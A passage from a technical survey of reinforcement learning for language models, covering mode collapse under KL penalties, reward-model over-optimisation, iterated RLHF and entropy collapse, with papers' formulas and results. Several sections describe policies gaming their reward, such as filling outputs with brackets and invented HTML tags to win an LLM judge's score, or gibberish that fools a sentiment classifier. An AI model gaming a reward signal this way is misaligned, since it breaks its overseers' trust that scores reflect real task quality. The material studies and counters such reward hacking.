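The expected update for each outcome is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so among outcomes with the same advantage, the more common ones receive larger updates. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.2. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.10 and 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward.

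As wrong answers disappear, the advantages shrink and the drift slows. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing. Both points limit the paper's argument that collapse is inevitable under this objective. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and the optimum is then π*, which keeps equally rewarded outcomes in their original ratio, although the paper says that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation.

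The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's share of the current group of samples. A common outcome still appears more often, but it receives a smaller reward each time, and the two effects cancel. The policy then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. For A, B and C, those probabilities are 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48.

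The authors, Sinha, Elango and Liu, tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known set of valid answers. They measured what share of the valid answers each trained model could produce. The baseline was GRPO with a KL penalty:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
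| Finding logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the method is hard to apply to RLHF. It relies on counting how often each outcome appears. With groups of four samples, the result on causal graphs fell to 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO. Long chat responses almost never repeat word for word, so each would have the same share of the group and the scaling would change nothing. The target also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores. Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example would move it to 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. According to the paper, the method does not directly apply to PPO with a learned critic.

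### Why nonzero probability does not prevent collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse. They use PPO to train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. Their proof starts from the same formula for π*. An exponential is always positive, so every response with a nonzero probability under the reference model also has one under the optimum, which means the optimum has full support. They conclude that the policy cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

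The proof is correct, but a policy with full support can still produce little noticeable variety. When β is 0.1 in the three-response example, all three responses have nonzero probabilities, but A would appear only about once in 3,700 samples. A set of 16 samples, the number Kirk and colleagues drew for each post, has a 98% chance of being all C. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring actions as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero.

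Full support is also too weak a test for collapse because language models normally have it, with or without a KL penalty. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so even a policy that writes the same summary every time would pass the test.

Juneja and colleagues add an entropy bonus to the KL penalty, which does make the optimum more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the effect: a bonus with weight η changes the optimum to one proportional to

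π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · e^(r(y)/(β+η))

The bonus evens out the reference probabilities and weakens the effect of the rewards, but each output's probability still depends exponentially on its reward. With β and η both at 0.1, C's probability in the example falls from 0.999 to 0.95.

### The same optimum under other algorithms

π* depends on the rewards, the reference model and β, but not on the algorithm that searches for it. In the final version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective reduces diversity whichever optimisation algorithm one uses. This includes DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues obtained by rearranging the formula for π*. If PPO and DPO each solved the problem exactly, with the same preferences, reference model and β, they would produce the same policy.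 With a small β, that policy could be just as narrow under DPO as under PPO.

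## How the policy exploits errors in the reward model

A policy can become narrow even when the reward model is accurate. Reward models also make mistakes, and PPO can train the policy to exploit a rare mistake repeatedly. The result is reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses eventually falls. Lambert also describes a milder form, in which too much RLHF makes a model wordy, flattering or rigid without measurable exploitation of the reward. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model, as it does in DPO.

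### The loop

The reward model is trained on comparisons of responses written by an earlier model, usually the supervised one. During PPO, the policy generates new responses, and the reward model gives some of them scores that are too high. PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not their scores are accurate, so the next batch contains more overrated responses and looks less like the comparison data. The reward model has less evidence about such responses, so its errors tend to grow as this cycle repeats.

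Online sampling gives PPO many chances to encounter errors in the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used up to 60,000 human labels to train a summarisation model, but the policy sampled 2 million responses during PPO.

Suppose a stock phrase appears in one response in 1,000, and the reward model scores responses containing it two points too high. A few thousand labelled responses would include only a handful with the phrase, perhaps too few to correct the error. In PPO batches of 128 responses, the phrase appears in about one batch in eight. Each time, the response scores higher than the critic predicted, and PPO makes the phrase more likely. Once one response in 100 contains the phrase, it appears in 72% of batches, so PPO reinforces it far more often. The critic eventually learns to predict the extra two points. Responses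 without the phrase then score lower than predicted, and PPO makes them less likely.

If the reward model underrates a good phrase, PPO makes the phrase rarer until the policy hardly ever produces it, so these errors do not build up as overrating errors do. The policy's responses can therefore fill up with overrated features even if the reward model's errors were evenly balanced at the start.

### Noise and unfamiliar responses

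Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish two ways in which selecting for a high score can disappoint. One needs nothing more than random noise. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, both measured from an average of zero and both following a normal distribution. Then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

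where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores two points above average is only one point better on average. Noise therefore exaggerates the gains from training. It cannot explain a fall in quality, because under these assumptions a higher score still means higher expected quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy can then write answers far longer than any the labellers saw, where extra length no longer helps.

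*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports a bias of this kind in a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Labellers made small edits to summaries to improve them. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

A reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries written by a supervised model and 62.3% of pairs written by a policy after reinforcement learning. The reward model's unfamiliarity with the policy's text may explain part of this drop. But labellers' agreement with one another fell by a similar amount, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the policy's summaries were probably also harder to rank.

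### What over-optimised text looks like

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies with different values of β against an earlier version of their reward model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

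The published examples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats. One Reddit user wanted to learn gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The other posts cover topics such as a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a job search, yet all eight summaries contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea that includes "pls". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but the policy used one template for all of them. Over-optimisation and narrowing can therefore appear in the same run.

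In an earlier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy produced meaningless text, with the same continuation for each of the three published passages: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability that it was positive. The classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, and that task didn't require it to penalise gibberish.

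Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The continuations became more varied and scored about as well, but they were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Unlike the KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not keep the text natural.

### Measuring the decline

Tracking the decline in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

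Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and the same kinds of prompt as InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues trained it with PPO against a proxy, usually without a KL penalty, and measured the gold score during training. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

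They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For PPO, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d )

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. This β is different from the KL penalty weight, which has the same symbol. For best-of-n, the formula is R(d) = d · ( α − β · d ), with different constants.

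The PPO curve peaks where its slope is zero:

α − β · log d − β = 0

log d = α/β − 1

d = exp( α/β − 1 )

At the peak, α − β · log d equals β, so the highest gain is β · d. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The table shows the curve for two made-up pairs of constants:

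| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | Gain with α = 0.3, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 403 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
| 600 | −0.49 | 1.08 |

With β at 0.1, the gain peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of 55 nats. Beyond 403 nats, the policy is worse than before training. Lowering β to 0.08 moves the peak to 245 nats and raises the highest gain from 0.74 to 1.25. Small improvements in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

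The formula is empirical and was not derived from theory. Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly by choosing it from results with n up to 1,000, then running best-of-n with n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well.

### What moves the peak

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxy reward models. As their size increased, α for PPO stayed almost constant, while β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues interpret a lower β as a sign that the reward model is more robust on unfamiliar responses.

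More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over a single pass, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from training. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

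PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did to reach the same result. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats, because the divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

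A less expected result was that runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score whenever they reached the same KL divergence, although runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores at that divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on the training settings.

Their design also leaves out errors in human judgement. The gold model defines the truth, so its labels are always right. Human labellers can prefer answers that merely look good, and a proxy that copied the labellers' choices perfectly would still reward those answers.

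### Steering towards more accurate scores

These results suggest using a better reward model or stopping training before the peak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes steering the policy towards responses that the reward model scores more accurately.

Their argument starts from the idea that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. If adding a few brackets to an answer makes its score jump, the score is probably wrong. A policy that has settled on such an answer is at a sharp peak, where a small change in its parameters causes a large loss of reward. Flat peaks should therefore involve fewer errors of this kind. Training can favour them by penalising the size of the gradient:

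maximise J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it from the difference between two gradients. It calculates the first at the current parameters and the second on the same responses after shifting the parameters slightly along the first. In one set of runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

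Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, using three sizes of Qwen 2.5. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the final answers against reference answers. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO, so the results do not directly involve PPO.

| Method | Win rate, 0.5B policy | Win rate, 1.5B policy | Win rate, 3B policy |
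|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No KL penalty or gradient regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at each size, and its advantage over the KL penalty was larger when the reward model was weaker. The KL penalty also clearly helped. All the runs used early stopping based on their win rate during training, so in this setting the penalty did more than early stopping alone. This limits how far Gao and colleagues' result generalises.

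A second experiment shows how much an exploitable reward can reduce accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, it solved 37.5% of the test problems. Ordinary training raised this to 72.9% when a rule checked the answers, but lowered it to 1.9% when another language model judged them, even though the judge could see the correct answer. Under the same judge, training with a KL penalty reached 55.5% and training with gradient regularisation reached 67.8%.

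In judge-based runs with a smaller policy, the outputs filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores from the judge. The gradient grew as this exploitation began, so a growing gradient may serve as a warning sign.

Theory only partly supports gradient regularisation. The proof assumes continuous actions with random noise, whereas a language model's actions are discrete tokens. A reward model can also overrate a whole family of similar answers by the same amount. That error is flat, so there is no sharp peak to avoid, and the regularisation could even draw the policy towards those answers.

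### Retraining the reward model

A more direct approach, called iterated RLHF, is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. In experiments so far, this has reduced the policy's exploitation of reward model errors but not eliminated it.

Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on fresh comparisons 19 times during a single PPO run. For news articles, labellers preferred the resulting summaries over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text 65% of the time. For Reddit posts, the figure was 64% in the paper's results table and 71% in its introduction. Retraining made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style. Ziegler and colleagues caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

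Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

R = k · (d/k) · ( α − β · log(d/k) ) = d · ( α − β · log d + β · log k )

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k. The distance at which the gain peaks and the peak gain itself both become k times as large. Four rounds with the first pair of constants above would raise the peak gain from 0.74 to 2.96. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when k is large, because each round would then be too short for the fitted curve to apply.

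Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the preferences. In each round, they used new responses to 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

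In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

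The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data, so the benefit came partly from quantity. Fresh data also helped by itself, since reward models trained only on the latest comparisons, the same number as in the first round, still improved substantially on the first round.

Starting each round from the previous policy worked much worse. Policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues link this to falling entropy after prolonged training. A policy that rarely varies its answers gives PPO few alternatives to reinforce, even when the new reward model is more accurate. For their prediction, Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the last, but with shorter rounds than these, so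 the experiment is not a strict test of their formula.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining the reward model can reinforce the errors it should correct. When the policy generates the data for the next reward model, each update changes both the policy's responses and what the next reward model learns. Both changes affect future reward, but PPO's gradient accounts only for the change in responses. This can lead to what the paper calls "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and the resulting data strengthens them.

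Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing part to the reward. In a simplified setting where the reward model learns from scores for single responses, the correction is proportional to

−( r − U ) · ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true quality, and ‖∇r‖² measures how much one training step on a response can change its score. The correction lowers the reward of an overrated response and raises that of an underrated one. U is unknown in practice, so a "lookahead" version instead uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the response was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its reward further.

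The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations. In each one, the policy wrote eight responses, the method selected one, and the policy learned to imitate it. A frozen copy of the Llama model supplied the preferences for retraining the reward model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions:

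| Comparison with standard iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The larger gain required information that a real training run would not have when selecting responses. The lookahead version had a much smaller advantage (p = 0.029). Neither win rate shows that standard retraining made the original model worse, and the experiment used best-of-8 selection instead of PPO.

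The setup may also have made exploitation easier than usual, because Gauthier and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the reward model to save computation. In their smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and larger reward models often aligned much better under standard training. This makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose most successful runs kept all the old comparisons and returned to the supervised model each round.

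Retraining also cannot correct errors that come from the labellers. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy, trained with fresh comparisons throughout, copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had looked for it as a quick way to judge accuracy. More comparisons from the same labellers would have continued to reward copying.

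## How learning from its own samples drains the policy's variety

Training reinforces a common response more strongly than an equally good rare one. Because PPO samples from the policy itself, the common response then appears even more often. This loop can narrow a policy even when the reward model makes no errors and scores the lost responses as highly as the surviving ones.

### Two correct answers and a wrong one

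A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum to get the probabilities. Raising one logit therefore lowers the probability of every other option.

Suppose a policy chooses among three complete answers: a common correct one with probability 0.6, a rare correct one with probability 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.3. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.7.

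When the policy samples answer k, the policy gradient adds A_k · (1 − p_k) to that answer's logit and subtracts A_k · p_j from the logit of every other answer j, all multiplied by the step size. The rare correct answer's logit thus receives three contributions:

- The policy samples the rare answer itself 10% of the time, which adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027.
- It samples the common answer 60% of the time, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018.
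- It samples the wrong answer 30% of the time, and the negative advantage adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021.

The total is 0.03, which is the answer's probability times its advantage. The sum always reduces to this product because the advantages average zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the same result for a policy whose logits are all separate parameters. The table shows one step of size 1, alongside a step of the natural policy gradient:

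| | Probability before | Logit change, ordinary gradient | Probability after | Logit change, natural gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 | +0.30 | 0.740 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 | +0.30 | 0.123 |
| Wrong answer | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 | −0.70 | 0.136 |

Under the ordinary gradient, the rare correct answer becomes slightly less likely despite its positive advantage, because the common answer's logit rises six times as much. If training continues in small steps like this, the common answer reaches 89% and the rare one drops to 6% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 5%. The common answer, initially 6 times as likely as the rare one, is then about 15 times as likely.

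The natural gradient measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities, not the parameters. In this setting, the change to each logit depends only on its answer's advantage, so both correct answers grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 6. The ideal update in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* also preserves the ratio. The widening gap therefore comes from the update rule and is separate from the objective's tendency to concentrate on the highest reward.

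Unlike in this example, a language model's logits all depend on shared parameters, so reinforcing one answer can also raise the probability of similar ones. Language-model training also rarely uses natural gradients, because they take too much computation.

### Noise from finite batches

The example uses exact averages, but a real batch contains a limited number of responses. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* isolates the effect of this limited sampling by giving every response a reward of 1, with no critic or other baseline. On average, this training should not change the policy, but in any one batch some responses appear more often than their probabilities imply, and the update raises their probabilities.

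Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and a batch moves the policy to either 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The first answer's expected probability is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next batch then comes from the uneven policy, and nothing pushes the probabilities back toward 50/50. The earlier runs that settled on 1 or 2 may have drifted this way.

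The paper proves that expected entropy falls over repeated updates of this kind. The proof also covers a reward of −1 for every response, which is surprising because training then lowers the probability of the most likely responses most often. In an experiment with this reward, the steps that lowered entropy were rarer but larger than those that raised it.

The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each step. For two answers with separate logits, this holds only while the more likely answer's probability is below about 82%. Above that, symmetric noise in the logits raises entropy on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that the effect of random rewards depends on how skewed the policy already is. In its experiments, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose during training on random rewards without clipping. So noise can unbalance an even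 policy, but it doesn't necessarily drive the policy to a single answer.

Subtracting a baseline, as PPO does with its critic, makes the updates less noisy. In the tests reported in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective*, policies trained with a baseline consistently lost less entropy than policies trained without one.

### The "wedding" argument

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute mode collapse to the way PPO calculates advantages. Their example is a policy that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Each word starts with a 50% probability, and the critic initially predicts a reward of 0. After each attempt, the critic changes its prediction to the reward just received.

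The policy first writes "wedding". The reward is 1 above the critic's prediction, so the word's logit rises by 1 and its probability rises to 73%. The critic now predicts 1. When the policy writes "party", the reward is 0.5 below the prediction, so the logit of "party" falls by 0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The critic's prediction drops to 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" is 0.5 above it, which raises the word's probability to 88%. This cycle can repeat forever, so one small difference in reward can produce an unlimited number of updates.

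Turner and Einhorn also argue that training can reduce exploration. If "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn a reward of 2, the policy may never sample that sentence, because training first makes "party" less likely.

The proposed fix, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares each reward with a prediction for the specific word. Once the critic has learned that "wedding" has a reward of 1 and "party" has a reward of 0.5, neither word produces further updates. The final logits are the original ones plus each word's reward, which gives "wedding" a probability of 62%. This policy is also the optimum under a KL penalty when β is 1.

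One commenter replied that the oscillation occurs because the critic's learning rate is so high that each reward erases the previous prediction, and that the more general problem is too little exploration. Turner answered that ACTDE settles even at that learning rate. The commenter is right that collapse doesn't require oscillation. A perfect critic would predict the policy's average reward, which is below 1 as long as "party" has any probability, so "wedding" would keep a positive advantage and keep gaining. This unlimited growth comes from maximising reward without a penalty, whereas the three-answer example shows a loss of variety between answers with equal rewards.

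Another commenter pointed out that collapse is sometimes the goal: a warehouse robot should always prefer shelving a box to injuring a colleague.

The experimental support for ACTDE is weak. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, it immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. With ACTDE, it did not settle on a fixed strategy, but the results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards random choice, so ACTDE may have avoided collapse partly by failing to learn. Turner later added that evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when writing the post.

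### Which updates lower entropy

Cui and colleagues give a general formula for the change in entropy after one small step of the ordinary policy gradient:

change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a | s), π(a | s) · A(s, a) )

Here η is the step size, a is an action such as a token, and s is the text so far. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. For the natural gradient, the second quantity in the covariance is A(s, a).

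In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.057, so the formula predicts that a step of size 1 will lower entropy by 0.057 nats. Entropy actually falls by 0.069 nats, from 0.898 to 0.829. The two figures differ because the formula is exact only for very small steps.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, divide token updates into four cases:

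| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The boundary between likely and rare is a probability of roughly e^(−H), where H is the entropy. When the entropy is 0.9 nats, the boundary is about 0.41. Chen and colleagues applied a modified form of clipping to each case separately, and entropy changed as predicted in the table.

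Entropy falls overall when likely tokens tend to be the successful ones. This is common in mathematics, because a capable model is usually more confident when it is right. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between likelihood and success while training Qwen2.5-7B without PPO's clipping. It stayed positive throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was lower on hard problems, where the model's confidence was a poorer guide to correctness.

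Some algorithms, including GRPO, adjust the advantages within each group of responses so that they average zero, but this does not cancel the effect. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that responses with positive advantages consistently had higher probabilities than those with negative ones, so updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it. Their analysis assumes small steps but doesn't require the logits to be separate parameters.

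A fall in total entropy can still be harmless. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* splits the entropy of the policy's answers as follows:

H = h(ρ) + ρ · H_correct + (1 − ρ) · H_wrong

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. H_correct and H_wrong measure the variety among correct answers and among wrong ones. Wrong answers are usually several times more varied than correct ones, so a policy loses entropy just by making fewer mistakes.

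In the three-answer example, the natural gradient lowers total entropy to 0.75 nats, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary gradient. But it leaves H_correct at 0.41, while the ordinary gradient lowers it to 0.38. Total entropy would therefore give the wrong impression of which method better preserves the variety of correct answers.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, using no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures exceeded 90%.

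A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero.

For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms gave almost the same curve, which suggests the constants depend on the model and data. Cui and colleagues do not consider the law universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models or training data.

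The law also does not mean that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving and surpassed that of a run without the bonus, where accuracy had levelled off early.

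Jin and colleagues also compared entropy with average accuracy on seven benchmarks during training. The rank correlation ranged from −0.89 on programming problems, where accuracy rose as entropy fell, to 0.63 on a test of following instructions, where accuracy fell along with entropy. It was weak on most of the other benchmarks.

Very low entropy may also be hard to reverse. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient cannot exceed twice the policy's entropy. The drop in entropy during Verma's failed bug-fixing run would reduce this limit by a factor of 14. A collapsed policy would then learn slowly even from a good reward.

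### Why clipping holds back rare tokens

PPO's clipping limits relative changes in probability, so it restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With the usual range of 0.2, a token that has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the gradient. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops this token from rising.

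*DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identifies this asymmetry as a cause of entropy collapse. In early runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy sometimes wrote nearly identical responses to the same problem. Tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The remedy in *DAPO*, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token whose probability grows by the maximum factor with every batch would then need 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the usual range. The policy must also sample the token in each of those batches, which is unlikely while it is rare. Clip-Higher kept entropy up during training. Adding it to the *DAPO* system raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, and all the paper's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%.

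The lower limit protects rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 and a negative advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability falls to 0.008, so a wider lower range lets training suppress it further. In experiments for *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, a lower range of 0.1 made entropy rise throughout training, while 0.2 or more drove it rapidly towards zero. Accuracy was worse at both extremes. Jin and colleagues likewise found that widening the upper range to 0.28 raised entropy, while widening the lower range to 0.28 caused the worst collapse. Removing clipping preserved more entropy than any setting they tried except the wider upper range.

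Entropy can also collapse without clipping. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared a GRPO run that made eight updates per batch with a run that made one. With a single update, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both runs, mostly within 50 steps.

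### Entropy flow and entropy control

Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update raises or lowers entropy, then total the increases and decreases separately. They call the balance between the two totals entropy flow. During the first 50 steps of GRPO, the total decrease was much larger than the total increase. They also found that updates to tokens at the upper clipping limit would mostly have raised entropy, which helps explain why Clip-Higher works.

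Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = ( D − U ) / ( D + U )

D is the total downward change and U is the total upward change. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5, which makes both totals 1.5 and the estimated net change zero. OPEFO kept entropy steadier than the methods Xu and colleagues compared it with, and it performed best overall on six mathematics benchmarks with two base models.

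Cui and colleagues had earlier found that a tiny share of tokens dominates the loss of entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance across all tokens was 0.003, but it was 5.65 for the top 0.02%. They tested two ways to restrain such tokens. Clip-Cov removes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the gradient, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

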